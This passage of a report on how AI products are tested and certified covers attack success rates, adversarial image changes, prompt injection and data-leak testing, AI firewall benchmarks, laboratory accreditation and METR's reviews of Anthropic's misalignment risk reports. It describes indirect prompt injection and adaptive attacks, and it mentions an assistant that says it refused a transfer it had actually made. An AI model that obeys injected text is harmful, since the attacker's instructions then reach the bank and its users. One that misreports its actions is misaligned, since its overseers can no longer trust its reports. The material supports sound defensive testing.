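| It reveals its hidden instructions | 20% | Other attacks become easier | Medium |
| It shows another customer's balance | 0.5% | A breach of privacy that a program can repeat | High |

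The average success rate, about 27%, would be useless to the bank. The most serious finding is also the one that works least often.

After the maker has fixed the faults, the laboratory repeats the successful attacks along with variations of them, because a maker can easily block one wording and leave the fault in place. It should also repeat some ordinary requests to check that the product still answers them, since an assistant that refuses everything would pass any security test.

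The German certification company TÜV SÜD sells *penetration tests* for AI, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. It describes five steps: a kick-off meeting, information gathering, the attack, the analysis and a discussion of the results. These steps do not include a retest, so customers should ask whether the price includes one. The company bases its assessments on the OWASP list, ATLAS and a risk management framework from NIST, none of which sets a pass mark.

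Official criteria also leave much of this unspecified. In August 2025 the German Federal Office for Information Security published a catalogue of test criteria for AI in finance, which combines audits with technical tests. According to usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), the agency's catalogues define no specific methods, thresholds or testing processes. Two laboratories could therefore apply the same criteria but put very different amounts of effort into attacking a product.

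### Attack success rate and effort

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed, or of targets the attacker obtains, within a stated limit on effort. A target is one thing the attacker wants, such as a particular customer's balance.

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries (1 − 0.99^100). A program can make 100 tries in minutes, so a product that blocks an attack 99% of the time may still be easy to break.

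Two products can also have the same attack success rate per attempt but differ in how the successes are spread across targets. Suppose a laboratory attacks two products on 100 targets each. With product A, every attempt has a 1% chance of success, whatever the target. With product B, the attack always works on one target and never on the other 99.

| Tries per target | Targets reached, product A | Targets reached, product B |
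|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1% |

A laboratory that tries each target once will report a 1% attack success rate for both products. Product B has a single fault, which the maker can probably find and repair, but an attacker can exploit it at will until then. With Product A, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed against almost every target.

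The report should therefore state the number of tries per target, the working hours, the computing cost and the access the testers had. These details also help the maker choose a defence. An attacker who wants one particular customer's balance from product A has a 63% chance of getting it in 100 tries. If the bank locks an account after ten suspicious requests, an attacker with one account has about a 10% chance, but an attacker with ten accounts can make 100 tries and still has a 63% chance.

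If several hundred independent tries of one attack all fail, the testers can be fairly sure that the attack seldom works. They can't conclude the same about attacks in general, because the attacks they test are not a random sample of those that attackers will think of.

### Small changes to images

Researchers have studied one kind of attack on image recognition in great detail. The attacker changes a photograph so slightly that a person hardly notices, but the product gives a wrong answer. Schweighofer and colleagues describe it as a constrained maximisation problem:

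max over δ of *L*( *f*(*x* + δ), *y* ), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here *x* is the photograph, *y* the correct answer, *f* the product and δ the change to the pixels. The loss *L* measures how wrong the product's answer is, and the attacker wants to make it as large as possible. The constraint keeps the change small. With *p* = ∞, no pixel value may change by more than ε. A common choice is ε = 8/255, which lets each pixel become at most 8 levels brighter or darker on a scale from 0 to 255. With *p* = 1, the limit applies to the sum of all changes, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot.

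The usual explanation for why such tiny changes work is that neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes, so the effects of many pixels add up. A very simple scratch detector might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 and add the results. An attacker who darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 8 levels and brightens all the others by 8 lowers the score by 10,000 × 8 × 0.001 = 80. If each pixel instead changes by 8 levels in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.8. A detector can therefore do well in a test with random speckle and still fail against an attacker who changes the pixels no more than the speckle did.

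The attacker in this example uses the detector's weights. Keeping the weights secret gives only limited protection, because a photograph altered to fool one model often fools others trained on similar data. An attacker without them can train a substitute model, alter photographs to fool it, and try those photographs on the real product. A laboratory with black-box access can do the same.

TÜV AUSTRIA's assessment has three parts:

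- **Attack routes.** The maker has to work out how someone could attack the product, which generally requires a meaningful way to measure the size of a change.
- **Defences.** The assessment covers which defences are possible and whether they are feasible.
- **Attacks.** The product has to face current attack algorithms that suit the model and its application domain. If it has a specific defence, the assessment must also measure how much robustness the defence adds.

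For the scratch detector, the attacker might be a supplier who wants scratched parts to pass inspection. The supplier probably can't edit the factory's photographs but could put a small sticker on a part. A limit on the sticker's size would then be more suitable than a limit of 8/255 per pixel, because a sticker changes a few pixels completely.

A laboratory can attack at several limits and report the smallest change that brings the product below its minimum performance requirement, though a better algorithm might find a smaller one. Schweighofer and colleagues leave poisoned training data, attacks on privacy and misuse of generative models to future work. A product can therefore pass this assessment even if no one has tested its resistance to data poisoning, which Article 15 of the EU AI Act names.

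### Hidden instructions, data disclosure and misuse of tools

A language model receives its instructions and the material it must process as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates the two. *Prompt injection* exploits this by adding text that leads the model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the maker's. The attacker can type this text into the chat (direct injection) or hide it in a document, web page or email that the application will later read (indirect injection). The victim of an indirect injection may be a user who did nothing unusual. A laboratory can test for indirect injection by planting a harmless instruction in a document and checking whether the application carries it out.

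To check for data disclosure, testers can fill the application's database with invented records that contain unique markers, called *canary values*. If a marker appears in an answer to someone who should not see that record, the application has leaked data. An ordinary text search will find the marker, so the laboratory doesn't need an LLM judge. The search should also cover translated or encoded versions of the markers, because an attacker may ask for the data in those forms.

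Attacks can do the most damage when an application has tools, for instance to send emails or transfer money. Testers replace these tools with harmless imitations and record every call. They should judge the result by the recorded calls rather than the assistant's reply, since an assistant may write that it refused a transfer after making it.

Testing the complete application also shows how its defences work together. Suppose that in 10% of attempts the model follows a hidden instruction to transfer money, and a separate permission check stops 95% of those transfers. The attack then succeeds in 0.5% of attempts, while a test of the model alone would have given 10%. But if the check allows all transfers under €100, an attacker who finds this out can request €90 and again succeed in 10% of attempts.

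### The attack on Changi Airport's chatbot

PRISM Eval's work in the Singapore pilot is one of the few published cases of an outside firm attacking a chatbot already in public use. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* describes the chatbot as four connected parts: a filter for incoming questions, a search through airport information, a language model that writes the answer, and a final check of the answer. The testers attacked a copy of the whole system and saw only its replies.

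PRISM Eval's program writes an adversarial prompt and refines it based on the reply. It can test for 17 categories of bad behaviour. The trial covered six, including disinformation, manipulation and violence, with about 27,000 prompts. An LLM judge scored the replies from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. A score of 2 therefore counted as a failed attack, although it is closer to the harmful end of the scale than to complete refusal.

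The program reports the average number of steps it needs to produce an unwanted answer. Unlike a success rate, this measures effort, but it would be misleading if it covered only successful attacks. The average would be ten whether the program reached all 100 targets in ten steps each or reached one in ten steps and failed on the other 99. A laboratory should therefore also report the share of targets reached. The AI Verify Foundation published neither figure for the airport's chatbot, so the case study shows how such a test works but not how secure the chatbot is.

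No accepted threshold exists for a public chatbot, so PRISM Eval compared this one with plain language models from its own ranking, although they differ considerably from a chatbot. The airport company had to judge the results by its own expectations. The trial mostly tested whether users could misuse the chatbot to produce harmful text. The program was built mainly for testing models, and the case study recommends adding more techniques specific to complete applications, to cover more kinds of prompt injection.

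The work took PRISM Eval about 50 hours and the airport company another 50, and the chatbot's developer spent about a week connecting the two systems. During the trial, PRISM Eval changed its platform, and the scripts had to be adapted before the remaining categories could run. A laboratory that wants to compare results across categories should freeze its attack program during the test, as it freezes the product version.

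### Presentation and injection attacks

The false match rate of a face recognition product measures how often it accepts strangers who make no effort to look like the person they are compared with. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 doesn't show whether the product accepts a photograph of the right person. In a *presentation attack*, someone shows the camera an artefact such as a printed picture, a screen or a mask. In an *injection attack*, someone bypasses the camera and feeds a recorded or artificially generated image directly into the software. A product that detects masks by checking reflections and texture may fail to detect an injected image, because the image can contain the reflections and texture of a real face.

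ISO/IEC 30107-3, last revised in 2023, is the international standard for testing how well products detect presentation attacks. It uses two error rates: the share of attacks that the product classifies as genuine, and the share of genuine users that it classifies as attacks. Testers calculate the first rate separately for each type of artefact. Suppose they present five types 100 times each, and the product accepts one type 20 times and the others never. The average is 4%, but an attacker will choose the type that works 20% of the time. With three independent tries before the phone locks, that attacker gets in about 49% of the time.

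Standards for injection attack detection (IAD) are newer. The European standards body CEN published a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024, and ISO and IEC have been working on an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. These tests cover the security of the phone, the app and the connection as well as the image analysis, so a laboratory needs ordinary security testers and people who can make masks. Mayhew (2026), in *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge*, reports that the number of laboratories qualified for standards-based biometric assessments is increasing. A buyer should check which of the two kinds of attack a laboratory tested, because a certificate for one is no evidence of protection against the other.

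### Attackers who know the defence

An *adaptive* attack is one designed or adjusted to defeat a particular defence. Suppose a maker collects 1,000 known attacks and trains a filter that blocks all of them. An attacker who knows how the filter works will look for wordings that it does not recognise.

Schweighofer and colleagues write that defences are still weak against such attacks when the attacker has white-box access, although the research they cite is from 2017. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 recently published defences against prompt injection and attempts to bypass safety rules, adapting general search methods to attack each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most had originally been published with attack success rates near zero.

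These attackers had a lot of expertise and computing power, so an ordinary customer might not be able to break the same defences. Still, a low success rate against a fixed collection of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will hold against a determined attacker. Real attackers may have months to learn how a defence works, while a laboratory often has only a week or two, so it should explain the defence to its testers and give them time to design attacks against it.

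Makers can use the same approach on their own products. The internet company Cloudflare sells a firewall that filters requests to websites. *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (2026) describes how the company attacked this firewall with a program that chose each new request according to what the firewall had just blocked or let through. The program ran six categories of attack in an authorised test environment and found gaps worth fixing by trying variations that a fixed test might have missed. The method works just as well on a filter for language models as on an ordinary web firewall like Cloudflare's.

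Keeping test cases secret is a weaker precaution than changing the attacks in response to each product. NSS Labs, which is developing tests for AI protection products, does not give vendors full advance knowledge of its cases. This makes it harder for vendors to prepare for the exact questions, but it does not by itself make the attacks adaptive.

### SecureIQLab's tests of AI firewalls

An AI firewall sits between an application and its language model and inspects the text going in both directions. SecureIQLab, a testing company in Texas, set out to compare these products in 2026. It considered 18, from companies including Cloudflare, Google, Palo Alto Networks and F5, according to its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026).

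The plan has 32 scenarios. Eight cover attacks on the model's input, 13 cover its output, and three cover the documents that an application retrieves. The other eight contain legitimate requests that resemble attacks, such as security training material about prompt injection or an order number that looks like a credit card number. The laboratory installs each firewall with the vendor's recommended default settings, which is sensible because many customers never change them. It runs every test case several times and combines automated scripts with manual attacks.

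For each attack, the firewall gets a score:

| What the firewall does | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocks the attack and logs it | 100% |
| Blocks it without a useful log | 75% |
| Logs it but lets it through | 25% |
| Neither | 0% |

A score that combines two properties is harder to interpret. A firewall that blocks every attack but logs none gets 75%. So does one that blocks and logs three quarters of the attacks and misses the rest, if all attacks have equal weight. Their scores are equal even though only the second firewall lets attacks through. Buyers should therefore look for the separate figures for blocked and logged attacks.

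SecureIQLab funds the comparison itself, and its *Independent validation. The layer your stack is missing* (2026) advertises criteria that no vendor designed. But the laboratory does earn money from vendors by selling them the right to use the results in marketing, and its *Bridging the Security Intelligence Gap* offers them "brand development" through testing. Vendors have two weeks to dispute their results, and the laboratory retests a product if it finds a configuration error. Vendors can ask to withdraw until the dispute phase ends, but only on limited grounds, for example that the product is not yet generally available. A product withdrawn after testing appears as "Tested, not published", so readers can see that a result is missing.

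AMTSO, an industry organisation for security testing standards, gives a publication date of 20 July 2026 in its listing for *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). No comparative results seem to be public yet.

Results do exist from a separate test that F5 engaged SecureIQLab to carry out on its own product, AI Guardrails. F5 states that it had no part in the design or execution. The laboratory used 19,679 attack cases in ten categories, and F5 highlights five results. The last column below shows how likely an attacker would be to succeed at least once in 100 independent tries at the same rate:

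| Category | Attacks stopped | At least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content and bias | 99.7% | 26% |
| Direct prompt injection | 99.3% | 50% |
| Sensitive data leakage | 99.0% | 63% |
| Excessive agent autonomy | 98.7% | 73% |
| Unsafe outputs | 95.7% | 99% |

The last column is only a rough guide because some attacks may always work and others may never work. An attacker who finds one that always works needs no further tries.

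TechTarget's *SecureIQ report for F5 WAAP and AI Guardrails solution* (2026), a promotional summary from F5, reports that the firewall raised the effectiveness of protection from 19% to 97%. If that covers all 19,679 cases, about 600 attacks still got through. The summary omits how many legitimate requests the product blocked, so a bank can't tell how many customers the firewall would block. It also doesn't report whether the testers adapted their attacks to the product, which leaves unclear whether the 97% would hold against someone who had studied it.

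### Red teaming and fixed benchmarks

Red teaming, in which people or programs hunt for failures, is good at finding faults nobody expected. A fixed benchmark runs the same attacks on every product, which makes the results comparable. Laboratories and standards bodies disagree about how to balance finding unexpected faults against producing comparable results.

Red team results are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the team. If one team finds 12 faults in product A and another finds five in product B, B may be more secure, or its testers may have been less skilled or had less time. A benchmark removes this difference, but it contains only attacks known when it was written. Makers can also train their products on a public benchmark without making them better at resisting new attacks.

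Laboratories can make red teaming more comparable by using the same team, time and access for each product. They can also estimate how many faults remain undiscovered by having two teams attack the same product independently. If one team finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with four in common, a simple estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. The teams have found 18 different faults, so about 12 remain. The estimate assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

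Two planned parts of the ISO/IEC 42119 standard deal with these methods. According to ISO/IEC (2025), Part 7, on red teaming, will cover risks, objectives and routes of attack, and how to plan and run a test and document the findings. Part 7 could make reports easier to compare even when the attacks differ.

Part 8, on systems that take and generate text, treats the two approaches as "fully complementary". The ISO/IEC proposal notes that government AI safety institutes typically combine several methods, and it aims to make results reproducible and comparable. It limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, so a laboratory could follow it without testing for poisoned training data. It also leaves out quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts, which makes the standard usable for very different products. But one laboratory could follow it by sending 50 prompts and another by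 sending 27,000. Their results would be comparable only if the standard at least required them to report how much testing they did.

Red teaming and fixed tests work best in sequence. The red team searches for new faults, and the laboratory turns each successful attack into a fixed test case with several variations. The laboratory runs these cases on every later version of the product and on similar products, and keeps some of them secret. It brings the red team back when the product or its defences change.

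## Checking the laboratories: accreditation, agreement and independence

A buyer can rarely repeat a laboratory's work. When a laboratory reports that a scratch detector classified 188 of 200 parts correctly, the buyer has to trust that it drew the parts at random, labelled them properly and left no failures out. An accreditation body may have checked that the laboratory knows how to do this, and other laboratories may have got similar results with the same product. These checks don't help much if the laboratory has a reason to want the product to pass.

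### What accreditation bodies look for

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to validate any method it has developed itself by showing that the method measures what it is supposed to measure. Many AI tests are developed this way. A laboratory that uses an LLM judge, for example, would have to show how many right answers the judge accepts and how many wrong ones it rejects.

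The laboratory must also work out the uncertainty of its results and report it where it affects the conclusion. For the 200-part test, the requirement is 90%, so the laboratory should report the lower end of the confidence interval, 90.4%, along with the 94% result. It must also look for threats to its impartiality, compare its results with those of other laboratories where such comparisons exist, and keep records that would let someone repeat the test.

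ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products. Whoever decides on a certificate must not have carried out the evaluation. The body may not make or sell the products it certifies, or advise their makers on them. It must also have insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities. Any testing used to support a certificate must meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025.

Certifiers of management systems have a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. UKAS, the British accreditation body, ran a pilot to work out how to apply it to AI management systems, with seven certification bodies in the first group and 12 in the second. BSI Group (2025) announced in November that it was the first to receive this accreditation from UKAS, having already received one from the Dutch accreditation council. The accreditation covers audits of a company's processes, not product tests.

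None of these standards is specific to AI. An accreditation body can check that a laboratory has validated its chatbot test, but it needs its own experts to judge whether the validation was good.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

*Repeatability* is how closely results agree when the same laboratory repeats a test with the same method and equipment within a short time. *Reproducibility* is how closely results agree when different laboratories apply the same method to the same product. Both depend on how much results vary from run to run within one laboratory, but reproducibility also depends on what the laboratories do differently.

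A comparison exercise can measure the two together. Suppose five laboratories each test the same version of a bank's assistant twice, with the same 500 questions and the same written marking rules. The figures are invented:

| Laboratory | First result | Second result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| B | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| C | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| D | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| E | 90% | 92% | 91% |

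The variance of each laboratory's two results is half their squared difference, which is 0 for B and 2 for every other laboratory. The average of these variances, 1.6, is the repeatability variance. Its square root, the repeatability standard deviation, is about 1.3 percentage points.

The five averages have a variance of 8. Chance within the laboratories accounts for 1.6/2 = 0.8 of this, because each average comes from two results. The remaining 7.2 is the variance between laboratories. A single result from a randomly chosen laboratory varies both within and between laboratories, so the reproducibility variance is 7.2 + 1.6 = 8.8, and the standard deviation is about 3.0 points.

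Statisticians multiply the standard deviation by about 2.8 to find the difference that two results for the same product should exceed only about one time in 20. This limit is 3.5 points for two results from one laboratory and about 8 points for results from two different laboratories. If one assistant scored 92% at laboratory A and another scored 87% at laboratory D, a buyer could not tell which is better, because the 5-point difference is below the 8-point limit.

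Almost all of the disagreement comes from laboratory D. The other four differ by no more than the variation between their own repeat runs would predict. The organiser would ask D for its marked answers and might find that D fails any reply that omits an optional detail. A clearer marking rule would then fix the problem, which extra runs at D would not have revealed.

A *proficiency test* uses the same kind of exercise to grade the laboratories. The organiser sets a reference value and an acceptable spread, and calculates

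*z* = (laboratory's result − reference value) / acceptable spread.

By the usual convention, a *z* between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a *z* of 3 or above, or −3 or below, is unsatisfactory. With a reference value of 91% and a spread of 2 points, D's average gives *z* = −3, so D fails.

If the reference value is only the median of the participants' results, the comparison can miss an error they all share. Five laboratories that use the same lenient LLM judge, for example, will agree closely. With AI products, an organiser can avoid this problem by building the test object. It could program an assistant to invent a fee in exactly 3% of its answers, or leave ten known security holes in it, and compare each laboratory's findings with those figures.

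Laboratories' results are allowed to differ more when each laboratory collects its own data. If a detector is 94% accurate and two laboratories each draw 200 parts to test it, their results will be within 4.7 points of each other 95% of the time if neither makes a mistake.

### The joint exercises of the AI safety institutes

Government institutes have run some joint tests of AI models through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The exercise tested the model's general knowledge, its answers in several languages, and whether it invented statements when it should have answered from a supplied text.

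The second exercise, in February 2025, used more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The teams tested two openly available models for five kinds of harm, including breaches of privacy and help with violent crime. Both an LLM judge and people graded the answers. The effectiveness of the models' safeguards varied by language, and so did the judge's agreement with the human graders. The network concluded that testers need translations that suit the local culture, better-tested instructions for the judge and clearer guidelines for the human graders.

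These differences are hard to attribute to a single cause. If French graders mark the French answers and Japanese graders mark the Japanese ones, a gap between the two languages can come from the model, the translation or the graders. To separate these causes, at least two teams would have to grade the same answers in the same language.

In the third exercise, in 2025, participants from eight countries and the European Commission tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on leaked information and fraud, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The network mainly wanted to study problems of method, not rank models. All three exercises helped the institutes improve their tests. None was a proficiency test, and none produced a figure, like the 3.0 points mentioned above, that a buyer could apply to a commercial laboratory's report.

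Repeating another team's test of a model is difficult, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The second team needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, some of which the developer may consider secret. Replication has nevertheless revealed programming errors in the original tests and results that depended on small changes of wording. The forum also says that assessors design their studies differently because technical standards for testing the capabilities of the most advanced models are lacking, which makes their results hard to compare.

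### Singapore's accreditation programme

Customers have had little to help them choose an AI testing firm. The AI Verify Foundation told EDB (2026), Singapore's economic development agency, that there was no clear definition of a qualified one. In May 2026, the foundation announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme for firms that test generative AI applications, to fill this gap.

It named the first five accredited firms on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. In May, AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) had listed all five among six interested firms.

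AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a page written before the launch, sets out the criteria. Assessors check the specific testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit. The other criteria are the firm's track record, finances, capacity to do the work, and commitment to do business in Singapore. Chee reports that the financial check is about whether the firm can sustain itself. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm has to apply for renewal.

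The foundation acknowledges that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. Tests by an accredited firm cover an agreed set of risks at the time of testing. They do not cover later changes, new risks or problems that arise when a customer connects the system to other software. Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, added that an accredited firm cannot necessarily test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The foundation recognises firms for particular skills, so a customer should check that a firm's recognised skills include the kind of test it wants to buy.

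The published criteria do not require a firm to compare its results with another laboratory's. Checking a firm's methods against the Starter Kit is useful, but the sample the kit gives is far too small for detecting rare failures, and a firm that followed it faithfully would repeat the mistake. An exercise with planted faults would test competence much better, and with five firms in the programme the foundation could already organise one.

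The foundation also wants the testing market to grow, and it offers to introduce accredited firms to customers. It charges no fees, so it at least does not earn money from each firm it accepts.

Industry bodies also run their own accreditation schemes. CREST, a membership organisation for security testing companies, has opened one for firms that test generative AI systems by attacking them. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, the scheme covers the whole application, including its search functions, memory, tools and any other systems its output can influence. CREST's members asked for the scheme because their clients wanted to know whether the members were qualified to test AI. Unlike UKAS, CREST and the AI Verify Foundation are not national accreditation bodies, so customers should ask who granted an accreditation and against which standard.

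### BSI Group, DEKRA and the EU AI Act

The Raad voor Accreditatie, the Dutch accreditation council, has accredited two certification companies to assess high-risk biometric systems under the EU AI Act. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reports DEKRA's announcement that it was the first. BSI followed on 24 March 2026 with what it calls a "temporary accreditation" (BSI Group, 2026). Both accreditations cover remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

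Before an accredited company can carry out the official assessments that the Act requires, an EU member state must give it the legal power to do so by making it a *notified body*. The company applies to the responsible authority in that state, usually with its certificate from the accreditation council as evidence of competence. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which can object.

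BSI Group's announcement does not mention notification. Biometric Update describes DEKRA as "officially authorized", but the only authorisation it reports is the accreditation. A maker that needs an official assessment can check whether a company is on the Commission's public list of notified bodies.

The rules for these systems do not apply until December 2027, so there is still time. The accreditations show that the council considered the two companies competent. But they came before the European standards were ready, so the companies cannot yet have had much practice with the final test methods.

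### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

A competent laboratory can still have reasons to be lenient. The maker usually pays for the test and can take its next product elsewhere. The maker may also decide what the laboratory examines. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, which leaves that judgement to the developers. If the maker controls publication, it can also withhold an unfavourable report.

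Public laboratories avoid some of this. New York State will open its own centre to test the most advanced AI systems, according to Spangler's *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul announced the centre in January 2026, with a donation of $30 million from Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and others. Under more specific plans released in November, the centre will be at Binghamton University and use computing power from Empire AI, a state programme, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). Its researchers will examine whether systems can be manipulated, produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026).

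A centre with this kind of funding still depends on AI companies for access, though not for repeat orders. Black-box access would not let it see training data, internal incident reports or unreleased versions.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The work of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, shows how much access can matter. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their makers' intentions, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

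Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained examples that the public version left out. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally expert reader who saw only the public version would probably have rated the monitoring too highly. The examples did not change METR's overall verdict, and readers who have not seen them must rely on METR's account of what they show.

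METR ran no tests of its own for this review and relied entirely on the internal report, so it could not assess anything Anthropic had left out of that report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed some wording and a point of method, but none of their conclusions.

METR had more access and somewhat better terms for its next review, which covered the risks of AI doing AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

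By then Anthropic had promised, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), to go further by giving a METR team access like that of employees. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives the terms.

| | October review | November review | New terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR sees | The internal risk report | The internal report and extensive other unpublished data | Internal tools, through six researchers with company laptops and office space |
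| What Anthropic can stop | The whole review or any part of it | Any non-public information | Only information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data |
| What METR can tell readers about cuts | That there were none | That Anthropic made cuts, and whether they mattered to the findings | Whether it considers the cuts justified |

METR's right to disclose that text was cut is valuable even if METR can't reveal what the text said. Readers who learn that an important passage is missing will trust the rest less, so Anthropic has a reason not to remove it.

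*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that accountants could not audit a company under such conditions. He also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

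The October review is some evidence against the first objection, because friends doing a favour would be unlikely to call the report far from adequate. The last objection seems to merit more weight, because one critical review does not show that METR would be equally frank if that meant losing access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot send its examiners away. Anthropic also writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which is sensible but does not address friendships or who controls access.

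### Evidence from other kinds of testing

The best evidence on whether testers are lenient with the customers who pay them comes from outside AI. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under the normal system, auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit, although the true readings were usually higher.

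For a randomly chosen group of factories, the experiment assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and their factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

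Competition between laboratories may make their testing more lenient. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

Only some AI testing resembles the Gujarat case. A factory that pays to find out whether a detector will work on its own line wants an honest answer. The similar cases are those where the maker pays and mainly wants the certificate, and other buyers rely on those certificates.

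The laboratories can reply that they work under rules that the Gujarat auditors either did not have or were not held to. The standards require them to protect their impartiality. National accreditation bodies reinspect them, normally at least every two years, and can watch a test in progress. Certifiers also recheck the product, as TÜV AUSTRIA does every year. A laboratory that loses its accreditation or reputation loses all its customers, and that risk should outweigh the fee from any one of them.

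A laboratory can also be liable for negligent work, but this gives buyers limited protection. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was auditing its quality system. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that such a certifier has no general duty to examine the products or make unannounced visits, although it must act if there are signs of a problem. National law determines whether patients can claim damages from it. A certifier that checked only what its contract required might therefore owe nothing to the people who relied on the certificate.

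Repeat audits have a similar gap if the same laboratory carries them out for the same customer. The Gujarat experiment suggests having somebody else repeat a random share of the tests. Suppose an accreditation body has a second laboratory retest a random 5% of all certified products, and one laboratory has issued 40 certificates to products that do not deserve them. The chance that at least one of these products is retested is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%.

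The accreditation body could also look for the pattern that exposed the auditors in Gujarat. In the 200-part test, a detector passes with 188 correct answers. If a laboratory's records contain many results of 188 and 189 but hardly any of 186 and 187, the body should check how the laboratory treats borderline photographs. This only works if the laboratory has to hand over failed tests as well as successful ones.

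## What testing cannot establish

If a laboratory puts 300 randomly chosen questions about fees to a bank's assistant and the assistant answers all of them correctly, it could still be wrong almost 1% of the time. At that rate, if customers ask 100,000 such questions a month, nearly 1,000 answers would be wrong, even though the laboratory made no mistake.

### Failures too rare to observe

If the assistant fails on each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The laboratory looks for the failure rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

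(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 trials it is 0.99%, so the laboratory can report, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If one trial fails, the same claim takes more trials:

| Claim | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 470 |
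| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The laboratory has to decide before the test whether to allow a failure. If it plans 30,000 trials but extends the test to 47,000 when it sees one failure, an assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 7.7% chance of passing instead of 5%.

A product that meets a requirement of at most 1 failure in 10,000 trials can easily fail a test that requires 30,000 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, it has only a 22% chance of passing. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%, so the maker needs a product about ten times better than the requirement to be likely to pass.

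Someone also has to mark the answers, and at two minutes each, 30,000 answers take a person 1,000 hours. An LLM judge is much faster, but if it catches only half of the wrong answers, a test of *n* answers in which it finds none gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

### Aircraft software

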